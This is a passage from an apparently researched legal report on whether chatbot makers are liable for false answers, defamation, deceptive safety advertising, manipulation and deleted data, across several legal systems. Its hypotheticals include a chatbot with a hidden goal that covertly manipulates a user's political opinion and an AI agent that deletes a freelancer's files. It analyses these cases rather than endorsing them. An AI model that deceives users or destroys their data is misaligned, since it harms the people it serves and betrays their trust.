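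In the United States, many courts follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the summary that supplied the rules on emotional harm. The section applies to people who, in the course of their business, carelessly supply false information to guide others in business transactions. The claimant must have justifiably relied on the information and belong to the limited group the supplier meant to inform. Investing one's own savings doesn't fit the phrase "business transactions" perfectly. Some states add restrictions. Illinois, for example, excludes companies whose information merely accompanies a product they sell, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service could work against it there.

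A negligence claim avoids the question of the machine's state of mind, because the court asks only whether the company took reasonable care. The main dispute is then whether the user's reliance was reasonable. A court would probably consider how much was at stake, how easily the user could have checked, and how confident the answer sounded. Greater accuracy helps both sides, because users have better reason to trust a reliable system and its maker can more easily show that it was careful.

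### The airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's careless statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website had said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused to pay.

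Tribunal member Christopher Rivers applied the Canadian test for negligent misrepresentation, which resembles the English one. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service. The chatbot's statement was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In effect, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is less accurate than another.

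Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and tribunal fees, for a total of 812.02. Rivers calculated the damages by subtracting the cost of two bereavement fares from what Moffatt had paid. Rivers's own figures for fares, charges and taxes give 670.88, so he seems to have made two ten-dollar arithmetic errors that left Moffatt 20 dollars short.

Rivers said that damages should put Moffatt where they would have been without the false statement, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at all at the full price. But the award gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described, which is closer to what a court would award for a broken promise. In a larger claim, such as one over an investment, the difference between these two measures could be large, because a claimant in negligence can recover the money they lost but not the profits a chatbot told them to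 expect.

Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The legal academic Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. It came from a small claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada offered almost no evidence. It was also an easy case on reliance, since the airline's chatbot was describing the airline's own rules. A general chatbot answers questions about other companies' shares and other countries' tax law, and its maker has no special knowledge of either.

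### Reputation

Defamation law protects a person's reputation against false statements made to other people. Because reputation is itself a protected interest, a claimant can sometimes recover without showing financial loss. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. English law does not generally require fault, but in the United States the claimant must show at least negligence. A public figure there must show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

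Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought the first defamation case over a chatbot to reach a full ruling. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Walters of defrauding the group and embezzling its funds. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claims were false, and he never published them.

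Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports that Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. She held in part that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link he had supplied and he had seen OpenAI's general disclaimers. That part of the ruling, which the think tank AEI describes in detail, is more specific to Riehl than the headlines suggested, since a reader who got the same accusation without the warning about the link would have had less reason to doubt it.

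She also found no fault. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, says Walters had no evidence that the company knew or recklessly ignored the risk that this user would receive false output. That test concerns the company's state of mind, as in deceit. Nor could Walters show negligence, because OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led the industry in its efforts to avoid errors. Walters had argued that disclaimers should not excuse a company that behaves like a neighbourhood gossip, who repeats rumours after saying they may be untrue (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025)). The comparison has some force because defamation law doesn't usually excuse people who pass on rumours with a caveat.

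Walters would have lost even without these findings, because he admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him and that he wanted no compensation for actual loss. American law sometimes presumes that a defamatory statement causes damage, and Walters tried to rely on that. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, explains that the judge rejected this because Walters's admission contradicted the presumption. Presumed damages on a matter of public concern would also have required actual malice. Walters could not get punitive damages, which punish the defendant, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that Georgia law requires such a request for punitive damages.

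English law would probably have produced the same result, since a single sceptical reader who told nobody else is poor evidence of serious harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case on damage. It is suing Google, alleging that an AI-generated search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It says customers cancelled contracts as a result. In mid-2025 the parties were still arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. Other American claims have ended without a ruling on damage. A court sent Jeffery Battle's claim against Microsoft to arbitration in 2024, and Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in 2025.

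German claimants have had more success, partly because they asked for orders to stop the false statements, and such orders don't require proof of damage. In 2024 a regional court in Kiel held a business information service responsible for a false notice that a company had too few assets and faced deletion from the register, and ordered the service to stop publishing it. Software had produced the notice without human involvement. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact funds itself.

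People can also sue over false statements without claiming defamation. In the *Complaint* (2026) filed by the law firm Edelson, a woman called Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to generate dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her. One gave her a "Final Integrity Score" of 26% and him 96%. She says that he used such reports to humiliate and isolate her, and that the harassment reached her parents, friends and professional contacts. She is suing OpenAI for negligence, product defects and unfair competition, but not for defamation. Much of what she describes is fear, panic attacks and stalking, which defamation law was not designed to address. She also avoids having to argue over whether such a score is a statement of fact or an opinion.

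### When the state sues

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. They also dispute claims that it is "trustworthy and reliable", and their examples of financial harm include poor tax advice.

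The false statements in these cases are the company's own advertising, so a court does not have to decide what, if anything, a chatbot knew. The states also don't have to identify a victim for every claim. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions*, deception in selling or advertising is unlawful whether or not it misleads or damages anyone. The Iowa Legislature's *Consumer frauds* contains almost the same words, and defines deception as conduct with a tendency or capacity to mislead a substantial number of consumers about something material. Iowa advertisers must also be able to show that they had a reasonable basis for any claim about a product's performance when they made it. This requirement could matter a great deal for a company that advertised its product as safe before it had finished testing.

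Kansas law also does not require that anyone was misled. The West Virginia Legislature's *Unlawful acts or practices* bans unfair or deceptive practices without mentioning loss. But Iowa defines an *unfair* practice as one that causes consumers substantial, unavoidable injury that its benefits do not outweigh. The state must therefore show real harm to prove unfairness in Iowa, but not to prove deception.

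The remedies also differ in whether they depend on loss. Arizona's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the statute's text on FindLaw, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was of the kind prohibited. Arkansas is seeking the same amount per violation, and a further $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person, according to The Next Web's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). These penalties go to the state and don't require anyone to have lost money. Arkansas also wants repayment to users and damages, for which it would have to show what users paid or lost.

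Consumers who sue for themselves face stricter conditions. A buyer in West Virginia must have suffered an ascertainable loss. Arkansas requires an actual financial loss that results from relying on the unlawful practice. In Arizona, as *Reliance* explains, the Court of Appeals requires private claimants to have relied on the deception, although the statute doesn't mention this requirement.

The Iowa Legislature's *Private Right of Action for Consumer Frauds Act* allows private claimants to recover losses of a reasonably ascertainable amount, but excludes bodily injury, mental distress and loss of life. This reverses the priorities of tort law. Someone who lost savings could therefore have a claim under the Act, but the user in the hospital case could not recover for the illness itself.

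Other states have sued. Florida went first, in June, and its claims include fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*), which normally requires someone to have relied on the statement and suffered loss. Texas followed in late October under consumer protection law. California's attorney general sued in November, alleging deceptive safety claims and calling OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026)). A public nuisance is an interference with a right that the public shares, and here too a state can sue without proving each person's loss.

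### The savings case under each claim

The user in the savings case lost 18,000 euros. Suppose the chatbot had wrongly said that a company had no debts, and the user bought its shares. The shares then fell, but 6,000 euros of the loss came from a general fall in the stock market that would have happened even if the company had been free of debt. The company behind the chatbot did not know that this answer was false.

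In English law, whether the user can recover that 6,000 euros depends on the claim. Someone who carelessly supplies false information is generally liable only for the loss caused by its being false, so the user would recover 12,000 euros. If the judge found the user a quarter to blame for not checking the company's accounts, the award would fall to 9,000 euros. Someone who lied would owe the full 18,000 euros.

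| Claim | What the user would have to overcome | Possible recovery (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit (England) | Nobody at the company knew the answer was false, so the user must prove recklessness | 18,000 |
| Negligent misstatement (England) | Whether the company took responsibility for the answer, and whether relying on it was reasonable | 12,000, or 9,000 if partly to blame |
| Section 552 (United States) | The same doubts about reliance, and whether buying shares with savings is a business transaction | Probably 12,000 at most |
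| Article 1240 (France) | Fault; the judge may compensate only a lost chance to avoid the investment | 10,800 if the chance was 60% |
| Tort (Germany) | Carelessness is not enough; the user needs intentional wrongdoing or breach of a protective statute | 0 on these facts |
| Defamation | The false statement was not about the user | 0 |
| Private consumer claim (Iowa) | The company's advertising, rather than just the chatbot's answer, must have caused the loss | Up to 18,000 |
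| State consumer suit | Penalties go to the state | 0, unless the court orders repayment |

Under the German Civil Code, someone who gives advice is not liable for loss that results from following it, unless a contract, a tort or another statute makes them liable. A paying subscriber would therefore do better to sue for breach of contract, where German law compensates pure economic loss and carelessness is enough for liability.

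The claims would be quite different if the user's own bank ran the chatbot and it gave a false answer about one of the bank's accounts, such as the charge for early withdrawal. The bank would know its own charges and, like Air Canada, could expect customers to rely on the answer. The user would have a good claim in negligence for the charge, and in most countries a contract claim as well.

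## Manipulation, distress and loss of control without further loss

In the changed opinion case, the deceived user is not ill and has lost neither money nor reputation. The only setbacks left are the manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and any distress the user feels on discovering it. Lawyers would class both as non-material loss, which is loss with no market price. Someone with a broken leg routinely receives compensation for pain and distress because they follow from the injury. This user has no such injury, so a court would have to accept the manipulation or the distress as damage in its own right.

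Since distress alone is not damage in English negligence law, claimants have tried arguing that losing the freedom to make a decision is damage, even if no further harm follows. They have had more success with data protection law, which in the EU compensates some people just for losing control of their personal data.

### Paying for a lost decision

Most judgments on the loss of autonomy, the freedom to run one's own life, concern hospitals. English judges came closest to compensating that loss in *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), decided by the House of Lords. Karina Rees, who was severely visually impaired, asked for a sterilisation because she felt unable to carry out the ordinary duties of a mother. The surgeon operated carelessly, and she later had a healthy son. The House of Lords refused to award her the cost of raising him, as it had refused other parents four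 years earlier. But by four to three it awarded her £15,000, a fixed sum for any parent in her position.

Lord Bingham thought the claimant in *Rees* had lost the chance to live "in the way that she wished and planned", but he said the £15,000 award was not meant to be compensatory. Damages normally compensate, so *Rees* is an awkward precedent for anyone who says lost autonomy is damage. However, Lord Millett, also in the majority, did regard the freedom to limit one's family as a proper subject for compensation.

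The Court of Appeal refused to go further in *Shaw v Kovac* (2017). William Ewan had died at 86 after a heart valve operation, and his estate said he would have refused it if the hospital had explained the risks properly. The hospital accepted liability, and the High Court awarded £15,592. The estate wanted another £50,000 for the invasion of his autonomy. NHS Resolution, which defended the claim for the health service, reports in its *Case of note* that the judges thought the admission of liability and the existing award had already vindicated the estate. Nobody had offered a principled way to calculate the extra sum. Paige, in *Rights without recourse*, adds that Lord Justice Davis distinguished *Rees* and worried about a flood of claims.

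Weightmans' *No damages for loss of personal autonomy due to failure to* explains that, under the ruling, a patient can still receive more damages if knowing that a doctor overrode their choice increased their suffering. In England, then, lost autonomy can increase the damages for an injury but is not enough for a claim without one.

The Supreme Court of Israel had taken the opposite view in *Daaka v. Carmel Hospital* (1999). Miassa Daaka went into hospital for an operation on her leg. Once she was sedated on the operating table, staff asked her to sign a consent form for a biopsy on her shoulder. Afterwards her shoulder stayed stiff, leaving her with a 35% disability. Most of the judges thought she would have agreed to the biopsy if the doctors had asked her properly, so the lack of proper consent had not caused the disability. On ordinary principles she would have received nothing, but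 the court awarded her 15,000 shekels, about 3,500 US dollars at the time, because the hospital had taken the decision away from her.

Justice Theodor Or gave the best argument for awarding damages for lost autonomy. If the law is serious about a patient's right to decide, he wrote, ignoring it must have a price. He gave little weight to the fear of a flood of claims, since Israeli courts had heard the same warning in other areas and it had not come true. He said courts should look at each patient's own reaction, and could award nothing to a patient who prefers to leave decisions to doctors. The sum should also reflect how much the doctor left out, and how serious and likely the undisclosed risk was. Justice Dorit Beinisch, dissenting, would have limited these awards to rare cases.

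The fullest argument against treating lost autonomy as damage in itself is in the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *ACB v Thomson Medical* [2017] SGCA 20. A fertility clinic had used a stranger's sperm instead of the husband's, and the mother claimed the cost of raising the child. The court rejected that claim and also declined to compensate her for lost autonomy, because it found the concept too contested to work with. Some people think autonomy means acting on one's present wishes, while others give more weight to long-term goals. They would disagree, for example, about whether a clinic respects an addict's autonomy if it refuses the drugs he demands after checking himself in.

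The judges also pointed out that damage in negligence means being worse off, whereas an interference with autonomy can leave someone better off, as when a driver makes a passenger wear a seat belt. Finally, they worried that almost any setback can be redescribed as lost autonomy. If that counted as damage, the asbestos workers in *Rothwell* could have sued again for loss of their right to an unchanged body.

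Even so, the mother recovered more than the costs of the pregnancy and the failed treatment. The court decided that her real loss was "genetic affinity", the family tie she had expected with a child of her own and her husband's, and accepted that as damage. It set the award at 30% of the cost of raising the child (Viswanath, *Singapore Law Review*). Nolan (2022), in *Negligence and Autonomy*, similarly would not treat interference with autonomy as damage in itself, but thinks it may be useful to recognise particular forms of it. Purshouse (2017), in *Autonomy, Affinity and the Assessment of Damages*, agrees with the refusal in both Singapore and England but sees problems with genetic affinity too.

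Continental judges start from wider rules. The French Court of Cassation held in 2010 that a doctor's failure to inform a patient causes a loss that judges must compensate under the open-ended clause that is now article 1240. It later narrowed this mainly to patients who were unprepared for a risk that then materialised. German courts read "another right" in section 823 as including a general right of personality. They award money only for serious violations of that right, and the typical claimant is someone whose private life a magazine has exposed or invented stories about.

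### From consent forms to chatbots

Some of Justice Or's reasoning applies well to chatbots. If a company owes no damages for changing someone's mind by deceit, the law of damages gives it no reason to stop. The user is also in a position like the patient's, making a decision without information that the other side has or could easily obtain.

But a doctor has a settled duty to explain an operation before performing it, so a judge can compare what the doctor said with what the doctor should have said. A judge has no such standard for political persuasion, because nobody has a settled duty to present political questions fairly. People also change their minds over weeks, influenced by friends, newspapers and advertisements, many of them misleading too. A court would need a way to tell manipulation from ordinary one-sided persuasion, and the medical cases don't provide one.

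The Singapore judges' objections apply with more force here than in a hospital. Suppose a chatbot uses guilt and invented statistics to make a smoker quit. The chatbot violated the smoker's autonomy if autonomy means acting on present wishes, but perhaps not if long-term goals matter more and the smoker had wanted to quit for years. Either way the smoker is healthier, and it is hard to say what damages would compensate. In the changed opinion case, a judge could not even ask whether the user is worse off, since courts should not rank lawful political views. The damage would have to lie in how the user came to the view. AI safety evaluators count something close to this as process harm, but to the Singapore judges it would look like an award for violating a right, and they thought negligence law should not make such awards.

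Courts might be more willing to protect a narrower interest than autonomy in general. They could protect people against covert manipulation of their political opinions, much as the Singapore court protected genetic affinity. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights already protects the freedom to hold opinions, though mainly against governments. Damages would still be hard to calculate. The Singapore judges could award a percentage of the cost of raising a child, but a changed opinion has no comparable cost. A fixed award like the one in *Rees* would avoid the calculation, but the court would have to admit that the money isn't really compensation.

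Israeli courts have already extended autonomy awards from medicine to deception. The case that led to the Supreme Court of Israel's *Tnuva Central Cooperative v. Raabi Estate* (2011) concerned a dairy company that added silicone to long-life milk in 1995 to solve a production problem and left it off the label. Tnuva argued that the deception had caused its customers no real harm. The court held that autonomy awards were not confined to medical cases, and that customers did not have to prove they would have refused the milk.

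The judges treated the damage as the anger and frustration that the deception caused, so customers who were indifferent had suffered none. According to the claimants' own survey evidence, 30% of the 220,000 customers were indifferent. The judges awarded 250 shekels for each of the other 154,000, or 38.5 million in total. Since nobody could identify these customers individually, the money went to food research and to milk for people in need.

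*Tnuva* is the nearest precedent for a chatbot that deceives many people slightly, and courts could easily reuse its method of estimating feelings from a survey. But users who never learn of the deception, or who learn of it and are glad of their new opinion, have no anger to compensate. The people a chatbot manipulated most thoroughly would therefore be the least likely to recover damages.

Israeli judges have since become more cautious. In *Yehoshua Klein v. Oil Refineries Ltd* (2026), the Tel Aviv District Court quoted a Supreme Court passage on the prevailing approach, under which consumers who lost only a choice, and had only marginal feelings about it, have no compensable damage unless the deception touched the "hard core" of autonomy. A political conviction seems closer to that core than a choice of milk, but no Israeli court appears to have considered the point.

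### Article 82

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Under article 82, someone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because of an infringement can claim compensation from the organisation responsible. The leading case concerns political opinions.

Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, used an algorithm to predict people's political party preferences from their social and demographic characteristics. The algorithm linked one man strongly to a particular party. He had not consented, and he said the prediction left him upset, exposed and less confident, although the company had not passed it to anyone. He asked for 1,000 euros in compensation.

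In May 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a claimant must prove an infringement of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023) explains that an infringement is not enough by itself because the regulation lists damage as a separate condition. The damage does not have to be serious, since the GDPR contains no threshold and, if judges set one, it would vary between countries. National law determines the amount of compensation, which must compensate the claimant fully.

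An English judge applying *Rothwell* can dismiss a claim for harm that is real but trivial. Under article 82 of the GDPR, the judge has to decide only whether there was any harm and, if so, how much compensation to award. Most of the later litigation is therefore about whether very slight effects on a person count as harm at all.

On 18 November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that even a brief loss of control over personal data is damage, without any misuse or proven anxiety. Strangers had used Facebook's contact search to match phone numbers to profiles, and in 2021 data on about 533 million users appeared online. One user sued for at least 1,000 euros. The trial court awarded him 250 euros, but the appeal court awarded nothing because he had not shown that the leak affected him psychologically. The Federal Court of Justice suggested that about 100 euros might be appropriate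 for loss of control alone. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports that the court confirmed its position in November 2025, in a case where data from a music streaming service had appeared on the darknet.

The EU's General Court awarded Thomas Bindl 400 euros in *Bindl v Commission* in January 2025. He had signed up for an event on a European Commission website through his Facebook account, and the website had sent his IP address to Meta in the United States without the required safeguards. The court held that this left him uncertain about what was happening to his data. He also claimed 800 euros for how the Commission had handled his request for information, but the court found that he had shown no damage from that.

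Awards are much larger when the harm has concrete consequences. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* describes a case in which the EU's anti-fraud office unlawfully disclosed information about the claimant. A university withdrew its offer of a professorship, citing the allegations, and medical evidence supported the claimant's account of damaged health. This award and Bindl's were made under the separate rules for EU institutions, so national courts may draw on them when applying article 82 but do not have to.

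Other claimants have received nothing. Freshfields describes a customer of a database provider who had opted out of advertising but, through an employee's mistake, received three advertising letters by post. A German court rejected the customer's claim for loss of control. heise's *Job application data breach* reports a later case in which a bank disclosed a job applicant's failed salary negotiations. The Court of Justice said that worry, anger and a sense of lost control can be damage if the claimant proves they felt them, and that the size of the award must not depend on how badly the bank behaved.

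The Court of Justice ruled on the subject again in March 2026, in the case of a man who had signed up for the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, asked what data it held about him, and demanded compensation when it refused to answer. It accepted that losing control of one's data, or not knowing whether a company has processed it, is in principle non-material damage (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). But SCC Online's *ECJ interpretation of GDPR on access rights and damage* (2026) explains that the claimant must actually have suffered such damage. A company may refuse a request for data, even a first one, if it can show that the person made it with an abusive intention.

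One way to reconcile these cases is by who ended up with the data. The Facebook users' details reached strangers, and nobody could get them back. The man who received three letters lost control only in that a company that already had his address used it against his wishes. Someone in his position probably has to prove distress. This explanation does not fit every case. Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, describe a complex body of decisions across Europe, some accepting such claims and others rejecting them. Wery (2026), in *Violation du RGPD*, stresses the need to prove a concrete loss.

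Ineta Ziemele, a judge at the Court of Justice, seems to lean the other way. In August 2026 she discussed a cyberattack on Latvia's road traffic authority in a television interview. According to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026), she said that all 1.2 million people whose data the attackers stole could claim for moral harm without waiting for anyone to misuse it. Her comments are not a ruling, but if each person received the German figure of 100 euros, compensation would total 120 million euros.

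### When the manipulation involves personal data

Article 82 does not cover manipulation as such, so a claimant has to connect it to their personal data. If a website's chatbot gives the same misleading answer to every anonymous visitor, the claim probably fails. Conversations stored under a user's account are personal data, and so are the company's inferences from them about the user's character or politics.

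The claimant must then show an infringement. The GDPR has no rule against manipulating people, though it requires organisations to process data fairly, openly and for a stated purpose. It also gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions, which a company generally may not process without explicit consent or another narrow justification. A chatbot that works out a user's politics from months of conversation and chooses its arguments accordingly looks rather like the Austrian algorithm, except that it acts on its prediction. The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative systems, but only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and it creates no right to compensation of its own.

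Causation is the harder step, and it requires the user to show that the infringement caused the damage. A user who is upset that the company profiled them can show this easily. A user who is upset about the lies has to show that the profiling made the lies possible or more effective, perhaps with logs of how the system chose its arguments. The 100 euros that German courts might award for loss of control would compensate for losing control of one's data, not one's opinions. A user could claim for a change of opinion only to the extent that it caused distress.

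### Claims for whole groups

An individual claim for 100 euros is rarely worth a lawyer's time, so much depends on whether many people can sue together. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users in England and Wales. He alleged that Google had bypassed Safari's privacy settings in 2011 and 2012 to track them for advertising. His lawyers suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. To avoid having to examine each person's circumstances, he argued that they had all suffered the same damage, loss of control over their data.

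The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. It held that damage under the Data Protection Act 1998 meant financial loss or distress, separate from the unlawful processing itself. Any of the four million could in principle have sued alone and proved their own loss or distress, but none could recover through Lloyd's claim. In 2022, Singapore's highest court interpreted that country's data protection statute the same way, accepting distress as damage but not loss of control.

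The UK's version of the GDPR has since replaced the 1998 Act, and *Lloyd* did not decide what damage means under it. In 2025 the Court of Appeal heard claims by more than 400 current and former police officers whose pension statements an administrator had posted to old addresses. It held that there is no threshold of seriousness, and that fear of misuse can count as damage if it is well founded. Loss of control over personal data without any fear or upset probably still does not count in English law, at least for claims about data protection alone.

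American judges reached a comparable result by a constitutional route in *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold an add-on that compared only customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others Americans may not do business with. Sergio Ramirez could not buy a car in his own name because a dealer saw an alert on his report, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. The credit reporting statute allowed damages of $100 to $1,000 for wilful breaches without proof of loss, and the jury's verdict, including punitive damages, came to more than $60 million.

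The Supreme Court held by five to four that a federal court cannot hear a claim for damages from someone who has suffered no concrete harm, even if Congress has given that person a right to sue. Concrete harm can be intangible, but it must resemble a kind that American courts have traditionally recognised. During the period in question, TransUnion had sent businesses reports containing false alerts about 1,853 people. This resembled defamation, so those people could sue over the alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because no business had seen the false alerts in their files. Justice Kavanaugh compared these unseen alerts to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The 6,332 also could not rely on the risk that someone would see the alerts later, partly because there was no evidence that they had known about them.

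The dissenting judges thought that a violation of a person's own legal right had always been enough for that person to sue. State courts are not bound by the federal rule, so a state could allow claims that federal judges would turn away.

### The changed opinion case in four legal systems

If the user never finds out about the chatbot's hidden goal, there will be no claim anywhere, and in Israel there would be no damage. If a journalist exposes the goal and the user is angry, the result depends on whether the company also profiled the user's political views without consent.

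| Legal system | The chatbot only misled the user | The company also profiled the user's politics |
|---|---|---|
| England | Not damage in negligence | Distress about the profiling is damage; loss of control alone probably isn't |
| Germany | Compensation only for a serious violation of the right of personality | Damage under article 82 if the user proves distress, or a real loss of control over the data |
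| Israel | Damage if the feelings are strong or political opinion belongs to the core of autonomy | The same, with better evidence of a serious violation |
| United States (federal court) | Doubtful, because deceit traditionally requires a loss | Doubtful unless others received the profile |

The German claim involving profiling is the most likely of these to succeed, but it might be worth little more than 100 euros. If the company had not shared the profile, the user would probably need evidence of distress, such as messages sent to friends after the journalist's story appeared. The company would reply that the user was angry about the deception and had barely thought about the data.

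## Deleted and corrupted data

The freelancer whose files were deleted lost family photos and a client database, a more definite loss than that of the user whose opinion changed. If a careless human assistant had burnt a photo album and a box of client cards, courts almost everywhere would call it damage to property. But nothing tangible broke when the agent deleted the files. The computer still works, and copies of some photos may survive on a relative's phone.

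Property law developed around objects that only one person can hold at a time. Someone who copies a file, unlike a thief who takes a bicycle, leaves the owner with the original. Whether files count as property also affects who pays for the lost work. If the deletion damaged the freelancer's property, the 5,000 euros in lost work are consequential loss. Otherwise, both the lost work and the cost of recovering the files are pure economic loss.

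### Damage to the disk

The simplest argument is that deletion damages the device that held the files. In the English case *R v Whiteley* (1991), a jury convicted a hacker of criminal damage to disks after he deleted and altered files on a network linking British universities. He argued that the disks were unharmed, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because damage to tangible property need not itself be tangible. Whiteley had rearranged the magnetic particles on the disks and so made the disks less useful to their owners. Parliament created a separate offence for this in 1990, too late to apply to Whiteley's hacking, but a claimant in negligence could still use the court's reasoning. English civil courts do not appear to have settled whether that argument succeeds.

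Saving a file also rearranges particles, so a physical change alone can't count as damage. The claimant must also be worse off, as the workers in *Rothwell* had to be. The argument also helps only the owner of the disk. If the photos were in a cloud account, the disk belongs to the cloud company, which has lost nothing.

German courts have been more receptive. Several regional appeal courts have treated the deletion of data as an injury to the ownership of the disk, which section 823 protects. A court in Konstanz disagreed in a 1996 case about a power cut, reasoning that data are not physical things. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice heard a claim that a twelve-year-old boy had destroyed an engineering firm's data while trying to install a computer game. It held that a firm can claim the cost of restoring its data if they can be restored, and otherwise compensation for their value.

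German criminal law forbids deleting or altering other people's data, and victims can sue for breach of a statute that protects them. Someone whose data are stored on another company's disk can try suing on this basis instead. But the offence requires intent, so it doesn't cover a company that deletes data through carelessness.

### Trespass and conversion

American lawyers might first consider trespass to chattels, the intentional interference with someone's movable property. The leading case on computers is the California Supreme Court's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees. Intel's staff spent time reading the emails and trying to block them, but the computers worked normally. The court held that an electronic message is not a trespass unless it damages the computer system or impairs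 its functioning. It reasoned that the lost staff time did not injure Intel's computers, just as distress at an unpleasant letter does not injure the mailbox.

The California Court of Appeal (2022) applied this to two people who alleged that insurance companies and investigators had copied their electronic litigation files. They had no claim in trespass because, as the law firm Severson & Werson explains, the files were not corrupted and their owners could still use them.

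Deleting data impairs a system, so the freelancer could meet the test in *Hamidi*. The harder problems are that trespass requires an intentional act and that the freelancer gave the agent access.

Conversion is a more serious interference, in which the defendant treats someone else's property as their own and may have to pay its full value. In *Thyroff v Nationwide*, an insurance agent lost access to his electronic records when Nationwide reclaimed a computer it had leased to him. New York's highest court held in 2007 that he could sue for conversion, and the Second Circuit applied that ruling in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mut. Ins. Co* (2007). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the ruling covers electronic records indistinguishable from printed documents. The New York judges saw no reason to treat virtual creation differently from "pen on paper or quill on parchment", according to Seyfarth's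 *New York Court of Appeals Decision Arms Cybertheft Victims* (2007). Photos and a client list would fit that reasoning well, but careless destruction is not conversion.

English law is stricter. The House of Lords held by three to two in *OBG v Allan* (2007) that conversion applies only to tangible property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid its fees. The Court of Appeal held that the company could not keep the database the way a garage can keep a car until the owner pays for repairs, because nobody can physically possess a database.

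English law traditionally divided personal property into objects that people can possess and rights, such as debts, that they enforce in court. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be property even if it fits neither category, and judges decide which things qualify. The Law Commission, which proposed the reform, was thinking mainly of crypto-tokens, which only one person can control at a time. Any number of people can hold the same digital photo, so ordinary files probably still don't qualify. Even if they did, a court would have to decide separately whether to extend conversion to them.

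### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American federal law against hacking, section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2015), defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. It therefore does not depend on whether data are property. Deleting a file, locking its owner out for a day and secretly altering it all fit the definition. The separate term "loss" covers the victim's reasonable costs, such as investigating the incident and restoring the data, and revenue lost because of an interruption of service.

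The Act is mainly criminal law, but it lets some victims sue. Most claimants need a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and those who rely on this condition alone can recover only economic damages. A claimant can instead show physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, an effect on someone's medical care, or damage to certain government computers.

The freelancer would struggle because the agent had permission to use the computer. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), a police officer searched a licence plate database in return for money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) explains that the Supreme Court's test is whether a person has permission to enter a system, or part of it, regardless of their purpose. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) adds that Justice Barrett linked "damage"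 and "loss" to technological harms such as corrupted files. Lower courts have since disagreed about how strictly to apply that remark.

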